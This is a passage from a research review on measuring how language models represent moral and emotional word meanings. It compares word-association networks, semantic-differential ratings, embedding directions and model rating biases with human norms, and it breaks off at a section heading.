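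The 66% and 55% are therefore only the shares of responses that appear in the list. About 15% of the most negative cue words are missing from it, so some of the most negative moral words in the study would be counted as not emotional.

Differences in word form could account for part of the gap. The list contains base forms, such as *bias*, but omits most plurals and other inflected forms. Llama's distinctive responses to *prejudice* and *discrimination* included *stereotypes*, *biases*, *stereotyping* and *prejudices*. The team evidently didn't reduce responses to base forms when building the networks, since *bias* and *biases* appear as separate responses. Unless they did so for this analysis, using plurals would have lowered Llama's score.

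Llama may also have given rarer words, which such lists are less likely to include. The evidence is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that at temperature 1, Llama's responses were on average about 2.6 times as frequent in Wikipedia as the cues, while people's were about as frequent as the cues. But higher temperatures made responses slightly rarer, and Xiang and colleagues used a temperature of 2.1. Rare words may have contributed to the gap, but inflected forms seem the more likely cause.

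The difference appears in Llama's responses to negative words in general, not just moral ones. The gap is 11 percentage points across all 6,941 words, many of which have little moral content, and between 8 and 15 points for the moral foundations.

The team's second measure of emotion, the responses' arousal ratings weighted by association strength, gave different results. For the large group, the average was 3.30 for people and 3.17 for Llama. People's responses were also more arousing for sanctity, but Llama's were more arousing for authority (4.10 against 3.78), and there was no significant difference for care, fairness or loyalty. These results don't support a general claim that Llama's moral associations lack emotion.

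Larger models' responses to emotional words even seem more extreme in pleasantness than people's. Vintar and Javoršek looked up pleasantness scores, from 0 to 1, for the responses to their 40 emotional cues. For negative cues such as *violence* and *betray*, the average was 0.37 for people and 0.29 for both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For positive cues, it was 0.73 for people and 0.78 for both models. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that the averages differ because people often respond with opposites, which pull the average toward the middle, while models almost never do.

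This result doesn't contradict the lower arousal, since a word can be very unpleasant without being exciting. But the comparison is uneven, because the models gave only three responses to each cue, while the human norms contain about 60, including many odd, emotionally neutral ones. A model's three most likely words will tend to be more extreme than such a long list. A fair test would compare them with people's three most common responses and use more than 40 cues.

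The concreteness result is more convincing. It is based on a larger list, which covers 98% of the most negative cue words, and a response counts as concrete only if people rated it above 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is 6 points for the large group of words but 11 to 13 points for care, fairness, loyalty and authority. High temperature is unlikely to be the cause of the gap, since it barely affects how concrete responses are.

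Rodriguez and colleagues' data suggest that the gap depends more on how abstract a word is than on whether it is moral. Averaged over 490 general cues, people's responses were 1.14 times as concrete as the cue and Llama's were 1.18 times as concrete, so Llama was not more abstract overall. People gave more concrete responses than the models to abstract cues, but less concrete responses to concrete cues. Most words for unfairness and disloyalty are abstract, so we would expect people to respond to them more concretely than the models even if the words' moral content had no effect. The larger Qwen2.5-32B had a ratio of only 1.05, so size alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

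Some of people's concrete responses also have little to do with experience of wrongdoing. *Black* and *white* were the top human responses to *racism*, and raters probably judged these words concrete because they were thinking of colours. Researchers could test whether moral words are special by comparing them with equally abstract words that have no moral content, such as *theory* or *average*.

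### Moral words in three models

Zhang and Ma compared people with the three models in LWOW. They took the 610 LWOW cues that also appear in MFD 2.0 and built one network for people and one for each model, using the same filtering as LWOW's creators.

Mistral's network and the human one shared 41% of the words that appeared in either. The figure was 32% for Llama and 30% for Haiku. A small vocabulary can explain Haiku's low overlap but not Llama's. Haiku's network had 2,213 words, against 5,639 in the human one, and 83% of Haiku's words were also in the human network. Llama's network had 10,066 words, and 62% of them were not in the human network. The team didn't measure the overlap between two groups of people, so there is no human ceiling to compare these figures with.

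They then used four algorithms to sort each network into clusters of closely linked words. To compare the clusters, they used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings agree no more than chance and 1 when they are identical. These are the results for one algorithm, called Leiden:

| Network | Agreement with human clusters | Agreement with the five foundations | Agreement with the ten virtue and vice categories |
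|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The other algorithms mostly gave lower numbers, but Mistral always agreed best with people and Llama worst. All the models agreed with people far more than expected by chance.

All three models' clusters agreed better with people's clusters than people's clusters did with the five foundations. Human associations, like the models', fit the ten categories better than the five, so they separate virtues from vices as well as one foundation from another. This supports Landy and Bartels's finding, from judgments about wrongdoers, that ordinary people don't organise morality quite as the theory does. An auditor therefore has no reason to call a model unusual when its moral words don't fall into five groups, since people's don't either.

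Zhang and Ma's last test, the prediction of independent ratings, covered thousands of general words. For each word, they found the words with the most similar associations and used the average of those words' ratings as a prediction. These are the correlations with the true ratings:

| Rating | Human | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
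| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Dominance | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Concreteness | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

People's associations predict how pleasant people find a word slightly better than models' associations do, and the difference is too large to be chance. The models' associations still predict pleasantness with a correlation of 0.77 or more, which would be unlikely if they were sterile.

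Llama came last on every rating, shared the fewest links with people and had the least similar clusters. The model that Xiang and colleagues chose is therefore the least human-like of the three in these data, and their findings may exaggerate how much models in general differ from people. The comparison isn't exact, because LWOW used a different prompt and an unreported temperature. Haiku did better than Llama with a far smaller vocabulary, so which words a model gives seems to matter more than how many.

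### A network method for implicit bias

LWOW's creators have since used the same data to study social bias. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, released in October 2025, adapts the simulation of semantic priming with which they had checked the data. The method has three steps:

1. Build a network from each set of associations, in the same way as Zhang and Ma did but with all the cues.
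2. Give one word, such as *woman*, a large amount of activation. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. The process runs for twice as many steps as there are links between the two most distant words.
3. Compare how much activation reaches certain other words from *woman* and from *man*.

For gender, the team compared five pairs of starting words and 50 stereotypical adjectives. The human network had the strongest stereotypes and Mistral's had the weakest. For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they tested whether activation went mainly to pleasant or unpleasant words. *Muslim* led to unpleasant words in the human network and to more pleasant ones in all three models' networks, while *African* had unpleasant connections in all four. The human network showed almost no difference between sexual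 orientations, but Llama's network connected *gay* and *lesbian* with more pleasant words and *bisexual* with less pleasant ones.

Some of the method's target words are moral, although it doesn't test moral concepts as such and uses no moral word list. The adjectives include *honest*, *loyal* and *compassionate*, and a comparison of *democrat* and *republican* uses words that evoke eight emotions, including disgust and trust. For each emotion, Llama's network leaned toward the opposite party from the human network. Such results show which groups a network connects with moral words, but not how it organises the moral words themselves.

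The findings bear on the words that changed sign. Llama's network gave *homosexual* and *immigrant* slightly higher scores than people's network did, and in this study it again has more positive connections for some minority groups. The team suggests that developers may have trained the models to correct certain biases and overshot. The difference would then come from deliberate training rather than from text or experience. The two studies are not independent, though, because they used the same human norms and versions of the same small model. The team also changed how it normalised activation for the comparison of parties because another method "was better suited", so that result needs repeating with the method fixed in advance.

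The method would be easy to adapt to moral concepts. An auditor could activate *betrayal* and measure how much activation reaches MFD 2.0's loyalty words and how much reaches its fairness words. Unlike summed moral scores, this method lets the auditor trace the paths between words. In the human network, for example, the paths from *feminine* to *forceful* run through words about sex, but in Haiku's network they don't. For *betrayal*, the paths would show whether the link to fairness runs through *cheating* or through a coincidental association between words.

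### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control would be to compare two halves of the human participants. This split gives a ceiling for overlap, and it would also give one for the whole moral analysis. If the two groups' lists of worst words shared only a few entries, or if *abortion* were positive in one group and negative in the other, the corresponding differences between people and Llama would mean little. For a fair comparison, Llama's network would also have to use half its runs.

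Other controls would each test one explanation:

- **Answering with synonyms.** Remove the links between words of nearly the same meaning, which WordNet can identify, and spread the scores again. If *prejudice* falls and *vomit* stays where it is, the original ranking of social wrongs came largely from Llama's habit of answering with synonyms.
- **The seeds.** Use the same number of seeds for each foundation and leave out the religious ones. The seeds were the same for both networks, so they can't create a difference alone, but they can magnify one where a network links them closely.
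- **Vocabulary and temperature.** Thin out the human responses until each cue has as many different ones as the model gives at temperature 1, then compare the two. This avoids raising the temperature to 2.1 to make the model look more varied.
- **Instruction tuning.** If *puke* and *barf* appear among a model's responses only before tuning, the clinical vocabulary comes from the developers' training and not from a lack of experience.

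Lack of experience is the hardest explanation to test, because researchers can't give a language model bodily experience. Comparing a text-only model with a version also trained on images would help a little with concreteness, but images don't convey smell or nausea. For now, support for this explanation depends mainly on ruling out the alternatives, and Xiang and colleagues ruled out few of them.

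No one appears to have replicated the moral comparison on a larger model. Xiao and colleagues came closest, with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, but they didn't analyse moral words, and their data are not public, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. But a partial replication would take little work, because LWOW's responses from Mistral and Haiku are available and Xiang and colleagues have released their code. Running that code on the two models' responses would show whether *betrayal* and *prejudice* have the worst results in other networks too or only in Llama's.

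## Semantic differential ratings of people and models

An association network can rank *betrayal* as the worst word in a model's vocabulary even if neither people nor the model rated it. With the semantic differential, researchers ask for the rating directly. Charles Osgood developed the method with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), and he thought associations were a poor guide to meaning. People respond to *needle* with *sew* and to *black* with *white*, but these pairs don't share a meaning. Someone who responds to *Mary* with *Sally* may only know that the two are sisters, and the response doesn't show whether he likes Mary. It is also hard to say how far apart two associations are, whereas anyone can subtract one rating from another. An auditor could therefore use ratings to measure how far a model differs from people, and in which direction. But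 a rating also depends on how the respondent uses the scale, which causes errors that association tests don't have.

### How Osgood arrived at three dimensions

Osgood compared his method to Twenty Questions, with questions such as whether *sophisticated* is hard or soft, pleasant or unpleasant, fast or slow. Such questions identify a meaning only if they cover the main ways in which meanings vary, and he did not want to choose them by intuition. His team therefore based the scales on a word association task. They read 40 nouns to about 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective that came to mind for each. *Good* and *bad* occurred more than twice as often as any other adjective. The team turned the most frequent adjectives into pairs of opposites and added three sensory pairs, such as *fragrant–foul*, making 50 scales.

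A hundred students then rated 20 concepts, including *sin*, *fraud*, *patriot* and *boulder*, on all 50 scales. Each scale had seven steps, and each student made 1,000 judgments. Every pair of scales now had 2,000 pairs of scores, one for each student and concept, and the team calculated the correlation for each pair of scales. They applied factor analysis to these correlations, a technique that looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could produce them. A scale's loading is its correlation with such a dimension. Three dimensions stood out:

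| Dimension | Some of the scales with high loadings | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad (0.88), honest–dishonest (0.85), fair–unfair (0.83), kind–cruel (0.82) | 34% |
| Potency | large–small (0.62), strong–weak (0.62), heavy–light (0.62) | 8% |
| Activity | fast–slow (0.70), active–passive (0.59) | 6% |

The three dimensions account for almost half of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest is error, and some must come from dimensions that the study could not identify. The choice of scales probably explains part of evaluation's large share, since nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were evaluative. Osgood recognised this problem and took the scales for a later analysis from Roget's *Thesaurus*. In another analysis, he removed the concepts. Forty students saw two pairs of opposites, such as *sharp–dull* and *relaxed–tense*, and circled the word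 in the second pair that went best with *sharp*. The same main dimensions kept reappearing, so they don't depend on the 20 concepts.

Honesty, fairness and kindness all loaded on the same dimension as *tasty–distasteful*, so a low evaluation score need not express moral disapproval.

### The distance between two profiles

A concept's scores on the three dimensions make it a point in a space. A concept rated neutral on every scale lies at the origin. The direction from the origin to the point gives the quality of the meaning, and the length of the line gives its intensity. Osgood measured the difference between two meanings as the ordinary distance between their points:

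*D* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²)

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the differences in evaluation, potency and activity. Suppose that people rate *obedience* at (1.0, −0.5, −1.2) and a model rates it at (0.2, −1.5, −1.0), both invented. The differences are −0.8, −1.0 and 0.2, so

*D* = √(0.64 + 1.00 + 0.04) = √1.68 ≈ 1.30

People rate obedience as mildly good, slightly weak and passive. The model rates it as nearly neutral, clearly weak and about as passive. Auditors should report the difference on each of the three dimensions as well as *D*, because the same *D* could also result if the model rated obedience as better and stronger than people do.

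Most studies instead report the correlation between the model's ratings and people's across many words, which can be high despite a shift like this one. Suppose a model reproduces people's evaluation ratings of 1,000 words exactly, except that it rates *obedience* and 19 other words about authority 0.8 lower. If the standard deviation of the human ratings is 1.5, the correlation will still be about 0.997. It would be exactly 1 if the model rated all 1,000 words 0.8 lower, or if it put every word half as far from neutral as people do.

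Osgood gave a similar warning about comparing whole maps of concepts. Suppose three concepts lie on a line, with distances of 1, 1 and 2 between them. For another group of raters, each distance is larger by 1, giving 2, 2 and 3. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly, but the second set forms a triangle, which needs two dimensions. Correlations show whether a model ranks words or distances roughly as people do. An auditor has to check a particular group of words separately to find out whether the model has shifted it relative to people's ratings.

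### How large is a distance of 1.30?

The best source of comparisons is affect control theory, which sociologists have developed since the 1970s. Its dictionaries contain average EPA ratings for thousands of words, conventionally on a scale from −4.3 to 4.3. In *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013), professors and students have nearly the same evaluation (1.7 and 1.8), but professors are rated higher on potency (1.8 against 0.7) and lower on activity (0.5 against 1.2).

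The theory uses these ratings to predict behaviour. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice, a little less powerful and more agitated than professors usually do. Equations fitted to people's ratings of such events predict these new impressions. Deflection is the sum of the squared differences between the usual ratings and the new impressions. The theory predicts that people will act to keep it low, for example by apologising. Hoey and colleagues also write deflection as *D*, but they don't take a square root, so by their formula the two profiles of *obedience* would differ by 1.68, not 1.30.

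By Osgood's formula, the two profiles of *obedience* are 1.30 apart, almost the same as the distance between *professor* and *student* (1.31). Different groups of people also disagree by about this much. *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments* (Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson, 2022) compared an American dictionary from 2012–2014 with three others, from 1978, 1998 and 2002–2003. Its figures imply a typical (root mean square) distance of between 1.0 and 1.5 for the same word in two dictionaries. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in opinion, since the surveys were years apart. Even so, a distance of 1.30 for one word doesn't set a model apart from another sample of Americans. A shift in the same direction across most words about authority would be much better evidence.

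The dictionaries generally agree less on activity than on evaluation or potency. Their correlations with the 2012–2014 ratings were 0.93 to 0.97 for evaluation, 0.80 to 0.92 for potency and 0.32 to 0.86 for activity. A model that matches people's activity ratings poorly may therefore match them no worse than another group of people would.

Affect control theory also uses separate ratings for each role a word can play. In the 2012–2014 dictionary, which covers 929 identities, 814 behaviours and 660 modifiers (mostly adjectives), *judge* has the values (1.15, 2.53, −0.22) as an identity and (−1.83, 0.71, 0.07) as a behaviour, so people rated judges favourably but the act of judging someone unfavourably. The distance between the two is 3.5, far more than the typical difference between dictionaries. Many moral words, such as *sacrifice*, *trust* and *sin*, can also be either nouns or verbs. If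 people rated one sense and the model rated the other, the difference could look like a moral disagreement.

Most surveys for these dictionaries have at least 25 people rate each word, so 5,000 words require more than 125,000 ratings and about 400 hours of respondents' time. Mostafavi and colleagues tried to replace the surveys with BERT, the older language model that HistMoral also uses. They trained it further on artificial sentences such as "Happy employee greets bossy employer", together with the human ratings of each word. For words held back from training, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.94 for evaluation, 0.80 to 0.91 for potency and 0.68 to 0.87 for activity. These are good predictions, but BERT learned to make them from thousands of human ratings, so they don't show how a model would rate a word if someone simply asked it to.

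### Asking for a rating or measuring an embedding

Researchers can apply the semantic differential to a current model by putting the scale in a prompt and asking for a number. This works with any chatbot, but the answer also depends on factors such as instruction tuning and the wording of the question. Alternatively, they can take the embedding of the word being rated and calculate where it lies between *good* and *bad*. The model can't refuse or give a socially approved answer because it isn't asked a question. But this method requires access to the model's weights, and the embedding ignores context, so *judge* has the same embedding in "a judge in court" and "to judge one's neighbours".

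Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used both methods in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They surveyed 1,750 Americans online, with an average of 24 people rating each of 360 words on each of 40 scales. They dropped 59 words that were not single tokens in the models. They also dropped 12 scales that were too similar to others, had ratings that varied too much (such as *liberal–conservative*), or had too few pairs of opposites to build a direction (such as *deserving–undeserving*). This left 301 words and 28 scales, including *kind–cruel* and *foolish–wise*. They ran their main tests on three instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

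To find the direction for a scale, they took ten pairs of opposites with similar meanings, such as *good–bad* and *great–awful*. For each pair they subtracted one embedding from the other and divided the result by its length. They then averaged the ten results:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻) / ‖*a*⁺ − *a*⁻‖

*N* is the number of pairs, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the embeddings of the two opposites in a pair. A word's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and *d*. For example, suppose there are two pairs and each embedding has two numbers. If *good* − *bad* is (3, 4), dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). If *great* − *awful* is (1, 0), its length is already 1. The average, *d*, is (0.8, 0.4), and a word with the embedding (1, −1) has a score of 0.32. Kozlowski and colleagues divide each pair's difference by its length before averaging so that a pair with an unusually large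 difference doesn't dominate the direction. FrameAxis instead subtracts one overall average from another.

### What the embeddings contain

The correlations between these scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues consider them high because subjective ratings contain a lot of measurement error. But averaging the ratings of 24 people removes most of that error. Even if two individual raters correlated at only 0.3, the average of 24 would have a reliability of 0.91 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The correlations are impressive for a method that uses no human ratings, but they leave between half and nine-tenths of the variation unexplained, so the score of a single word such as *obedience* means little.

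The embeddings resemble people's ratings more closely in how the scales relate to one another. For example, people who rate a thing as soft also tend to rate it as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales, once from the human ratings and once from the embeddings of Gemma 3 12B. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82 for the 301 words, and at 0.73 when the embeddings covered Gemma's entire vocabulary. The relations between scales were weaker in the embeddings than in people's ratings.

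The relations between scales also appear to matter for accuracy. Earlier researchers had suggested whitening, a transformation that removes shared variation from the embedding space so that changing one property affects others less. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied it, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. This suggests that the overlap between properties such as softness and kindness is part of what the model has learned about words.

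They then looked for underlying dimensions with principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis. Three components accounted for between 40 and 55% of the variance in the 28 scales, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the scales had been unrelated. In the human ratings, the components matched evaluation, potency and activity. In Gemma, the first was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second was a different dimension that the team calls vibrancy. It ran from words like *plain* and *slow* to words like *spicy* and *fiery*, and its main scales were *blank–colorful* and *bland–savory*.

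The lack of a clear potency component could matter a great deal for an audit of moral concepts, because *obedience*, *authority* and *tradition* are partly about power. The invented profiles above also differed most in potency. Gemma's embeddings may still contain information about power, since a *strong–weak* direction could exist without being one of the three main components. But an auditor who reduced the embeddings to three dimensions and gave them Osgood's names would mistake a difference in vibrancy for a difference in power.

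### Moving a word in the embedding space

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings affect a model's answers. They asked Gemma whether it associated a word, such as *winter*, more with *kind* or with *cruel*, and began the model's reply so that the next word would be one of the two. They did this for all ten pairs of opposites, with the two words in both orders, and recorded the probability of each word. Then they moved the embedding of *winter* along a different scale, for example toward *beautiful*, and asked again.

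The push was 35% as long as the embedding, and the team then restored the embedding to its original length. If *winter* had a score of 0 on *beautiful–ugly*, these two steps would raise the score to about 0.33. Trial runs suggested that a push of this size left the model's output coherent and the word's basic meaning intact.

Moving a word toward *beautiful* also made the model more likely to call it *kind*. These side effects were larger for scales whose directions were closer together. In the smallest Gemma model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs. They were smaller but still clear in the larger Gemma models, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed similar patterns.

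Part of this result is simple geometry, since if two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word along one necessarily moves it a little along the other. The model's answers also moved, which is the important finding because it means an embedding's position can influence a prompted rating. The experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary rating comes from the embedding, since the later layers add much information. But it does suggest that a developer who tried to make a model treat *obedience* as better might also make it treat obedience as kinder or healthier.

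### Axes that overlap

*D* works best when the three dimensions are independent, because otherwise it counts the same difference more than once. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, May 2026) provides an example with the related dimensions of valence, arousal and dominance. It used GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, instead of a language model, and derived its directions from people's ratings of 13,915 words instead of pairs of opposites. For each dimension, a regression found the direction in the embedding space that best predicted the ratings, with correlations of 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal.

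Plisiecki then placed 27 emotions in this space, using Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with emotions. Joy and love were at the pleasant end of the valence axis, and fear, anger and annoyance were at the unpleasant end. The emotions' positions on dominance were almost the same as on valence, with a correlation of 0.96, and dominance rose by about 0.91 for each one-unit rise in valence. If two groups' ratings differed by 0.8 in valence alone, this overlap would add a difference of 0.73 in dominance and raise *D* from 0.8 to 1.08. After Plisiecki removed the overlap, anger and disgust scored slightly higher on dominance than fear and nervousness, as theories of emotion predict.

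Evaluation and potency also overlap in people's ratings, though apparently less. In Mostafavi and colleagues' data, the two correlated at 0.55 for identities and 0.59 for behaviours. The comparison is loose because emotions are a special group of words. An auditor can check for this overlap by computing the correlation in both the model's and people's ratings before calculating any distances.

The study also placed personality traits in the space, based on questionnaire answers from 307,313 people. Most broad traits had plausible positions, with conscientiousness pleasant and calm and neuroticism unpleasant and agitated. The exception was agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, for which the regression found no significant direction. Some of its questions mention other people's suffering, so they contain unpleasant words even though the trait itself isn't unpleasant. An auditor who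 derives a direction for care from sentences about harm could have the same problem.

### Response habits in prompted ratings

Some people rate everything high, and others avoid the ends of a scale. Models have similar biases. Suppose one model rates *loyalty*, *obedience* and *betrayal* at 6, 5 and 2 on a seven-point scale from bad to good, and another rates them at 5, 4 and 1. The second model's ratings are all one point lower, which is a response bias. If it had rated *obedience* at 2 instead of 4, most of the additional difference would be specific to that word.

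Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these two kinds of difference on a large scale. In a study released in April 2026, they asked ten open models with up to 235 billion parameters to rate 107,083 words on 14 properties, five times each at temperature 1, for a total of about 75 million ratings. They then split each rating into five parts:

*y* = *μ* + *τ* + *β* + *ι* + *ε*

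- *μ* is the average of all ratings of the property.
- *τ* is the word's deviation from that average, shared by all the models.
- *β* is the model's bias, which is the same for every word.
- *ι* is the model's idiosyncrasy, meaning how it departs from the other models on this particular word.
- *ε* is what varies between repetitions.

On average, 32% of the variance was shared and 17% was idiosyncratic. The remaining half or so was bias or noise, which an auditor could mistake for a difference in meaning. The idiosyncrasies were systematic, in that a model's deviations on one property were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other properties as from another model's. The idiosyncratic share of the variance was largest for whether a word seems masculine or feminine (34%) and smallest for valence (5%). Models thus differ little in which particular words they rate as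 pleasant, although they could all still differ from people. Each model's average correlation with human ratings across the 14 properties was between 0.48 and 0.67.

The 14 properties included morality, and Kriegmair and Wulff found substantial bias in these ratings. However, the models rated how strongly they relate a word to morality, rules or other things that govern "my behavior". *Loyalty* and *betrayal* could both get the highest rating, because the ratings measure moral relevance rather than moral approval. The wording may also have increased the bias, since models may vary in how readily they accept any statement about their own behaviour.

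The method only removes biases that shift every rating by the same amount. If one model uses the whole scale and another stays close to the middle, their ratings differ more toward the ends of the scale. The formula would count this difference as idiosyncrasy, although it also comes from a response habit. Part of the 17% may come from such habits. Auditors could remove differences in scale use by converting each model's ratings to standard deviations from its own average.

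Correcting for bias can change a single word's result considerably. Suppose the model that rated *obedience* 1.0 lower in potency than people did also rated the average word 0.6 lower. Only 0.4 of the difference would then be specific to *obedience*, and *D* would fall from 1.30 to 0.92. Auditors should estimate a model's bias from a wide range of words, because estimating it from moral words alone could remove the difference they want to measure.

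Averaging repeated ratings also helps. For all ten models, the average of five ratings at temperature 1 agreed better with people than a single rating at temperature 0, by 0.03 on average. The gain is small but takes little extra effort. Individual people's ratings also vary when repeated, so Osgood treated a difference between two respondents as real only if it was larger than one person would typically show when retested.

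### Too little variation and too much consistency

Models may also give nearly identical ratings to words that people distinguish. Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* describes a study by Hiromichi Hagihara and colleagues at the University of Osaka that asked several models to rate 695 early-learned words on 21 properties and compared the answers with human norms. Models and people agreed well on concreteness overall. But people's concreteness ratings of prepositions and conjunctions varied widely, while the models consistently rated these words as very abstract. The good overall correlation concealed this poor agreement, and the same could happen with words about authority.

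Some models also exaggerated the relations between properties. For example, children tend to learn concrete words earlier, and this tendency was stronger in some models' ratings than in people's. These models may have learned the general rule and applied it more consistently than people do. The same could happen with moral words. People may regard *obedience* as weak but good, and *tyranny* as strong but bad. A model that relied too heavily on the association between goodness and strength would rate *obedience* as less good and *tyranny* as less bad than people do, even if it had no particular view of authority.

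The source of such exaggeration is unclear. In Gemma's embeddings, the scales were less closely related than in people's ratings. If they are more closely related in a model's prompted ratings than in people's, the cause must be in the model's later layers or in how it responds to rating tasks. Running both tests on the same model and the same words would help show which.

### Which studies rated moral words

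Most of these studies used general vocabulary, and none reports separate results for a set of moral words:

| Source | What was rated | Moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Osgood | 20 concepts, by students | A few concepts, such as *sin* and *fraud* |
| Mostafavi and colleagues | About 2,400 identities, behaviours and modifiers, by people and BERT | Some moral words among the rest |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | 301 words, by people and from embeddings | Some words, such as *thief*, and some scales, such as *kind–cruel* |
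| Plisiecki | 13,915 words, by people and from GloVe | Some moral words among the rest |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | 107,083 words, by ten models | One of 14 questions, on moral relevance |
| Asia Research News | 695 early-learned words, by several models | General vocabulary only |

The missing comparison would not take much work. An auditor could take the MFD 2.0 words that also appear in an EPA dictionary and ask several models to rate them on the dictionary's scales, telling them whether each word is an identity, a behaviour or a modifier. The models would also rate a few hundred words with similar human scores but no moral content. If the models rated *obedience*, *duty* and *respect* as weaker and worse than people do, but rated the nonmoral words much as people do, neither response bias nor a general link between strength and goodness could easily explain the difference.

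## Telling moral goodness apart from other kinds of goodness

A good–bad scale applies to tasty food, fine weather and kind acts alike. It is least informative about words whose pleasantness and moral standing differ. *Surgery* is unpleasant and *vomit* is disgusting, but neither is morally wrong. A *bribe* is wrong but may be welcome to the official who gets it. If a model and people score such words differently, they may disagree only about what is pleasant. An auditor must rule this out to support the third premise of the audit argument.

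### What discriminant validity requires here

A moral score has discriminant validity if its agreement with people's moral judgments is not fully explained by its agreement with their feelings. Ordinary vocabulary is a poor test of this, because most wrong things are also unpleasant. A score that measured only pleasantness would still rate *murder* as very bad and *kindness* as very good, so it would look like a decent measure of morality.

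A partial correlation can separate the two. It estimates how closely two sets of scores would agree among words with the same valence. If *m* stands for the model's moral scores, *h* for people's moral ratings and *v* for people's valence ratings, then

*r*(*mh*, given *v*) = (*r*(*mh*) − *r*(*mv*) · *r*(*hv*)) / √((1 − *r*(*mv*)²)(1 − *r*(*hv*)²))

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's scores correlate at 0.70 with people's moral ratings and at 0.80 with their valence (pleasantness) ratings, and that the two human ratings correlate at 0.75. Controlling for valence, the correlation between the model's scores and the moral ratings falls to 0.25, so most of the apparent moral agreement came from pleasantness. If the model's scores had correlated with valence at 0.60 instead, with the other figures unchanged, the partial correlation would be 0.47.

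Controlling for valence can correct too little or too much. Random error in the valence ratings leaves some of the influence of pleasantness in the result. But people may find *betrayal* unpleasant because they think it wrong, in which case controlling for valence removes part of what the auditor wants to measure. Words like *surgery* and *bribe* help with both problems because their moral and valence ratings differ.

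### The moral direction in BERT

An early attempt to find morality inside a language model shows why this matters. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a single direction in BERT, the older language model, that runs from what one should do to what one shouldn't. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, describe four steps:

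1. They chose 64 verbs, including *thank*, *help*, *eat*, *travel*, *steal* and *murder*.
2. They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I steal?" and "Is it polite to steal?", and averaged the embeddings of the ten. For this they used a version of BERT with extra training in representing whole sentences.
3. They applied principal components analysis to the 64 averages. The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance, and they took it as the moral direction.
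4. They scored other phrases by their position along this direction and divided by the most extreme score, that of "kill people", so that scores ran from −1 to 1.

To check the scores, they asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 people online to answer yes or no to 117 such questions. The scores correlated with the share of yes answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group. The scores also depended on the verb's object, since killing people scored −1.0 and killing time scored 0.4.

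However, the direction may have tracked sentiment as much as morality. Many of the positive verbs, such as *relax*, *enjoy* and *cuddle*, describe pleasant activities that have no particular moral merit, while most of the negative ones describe serious harm. Principal components analysis finds the largest difference among the verbs, whether or not that difference is moral. The human answers have a similar problem. Nearly everyone said yes to having savings and having fun, presumably because these are sensible or enjoyable. The correlation of 0.78 with these answers shows that BERT's scores reflect what people recommend, often for reasons other than morality.

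Schramowski and colleagues also derived directions from three random sets of common verbs, which correlated with the human answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. They took the lower correlations as support for their own choice of verbs. But the first two sets consisted mostly of verbs like *fish*, *brush*, *fold* and *cook*, with only a few morally loaded ones like *exploit* and *forgive*. If sets like these can produce correlations around 0.6, the direction probably captures general approval. A direction based on a different list of dos and don'ts correlated with the original at 0.92, which is good evidence of reliability but not of validity.

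Individual scores support this. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), the preliminary version of the work, "have fun" scored 3.78 toward the good end of one scale and "be moral" only 0.55. On a second scale, "be moral" fell on the bad side. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to film subtitles. An English model scored "They're dying to meet you" at 0.73, although the team notes that the sentence expresses positive sentiment and no real moral concern. The same model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of the words "like you". The method also often failed on negation, and it assigns a moral score to any sentence, even one unrelated to morality.

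Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023) tested this more directly in *Value as Semantic Embedding*. They tried to extract moral value and hedonic value (what is good for oneself) separately from embeddings of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both were distinct from an unrelated control property, but not from each other. "Winning the lottery" got a high moral score and "losing my wallet" a low one, though the first is luck and the second an accident.

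### Sentences that separate morality from grammar and price

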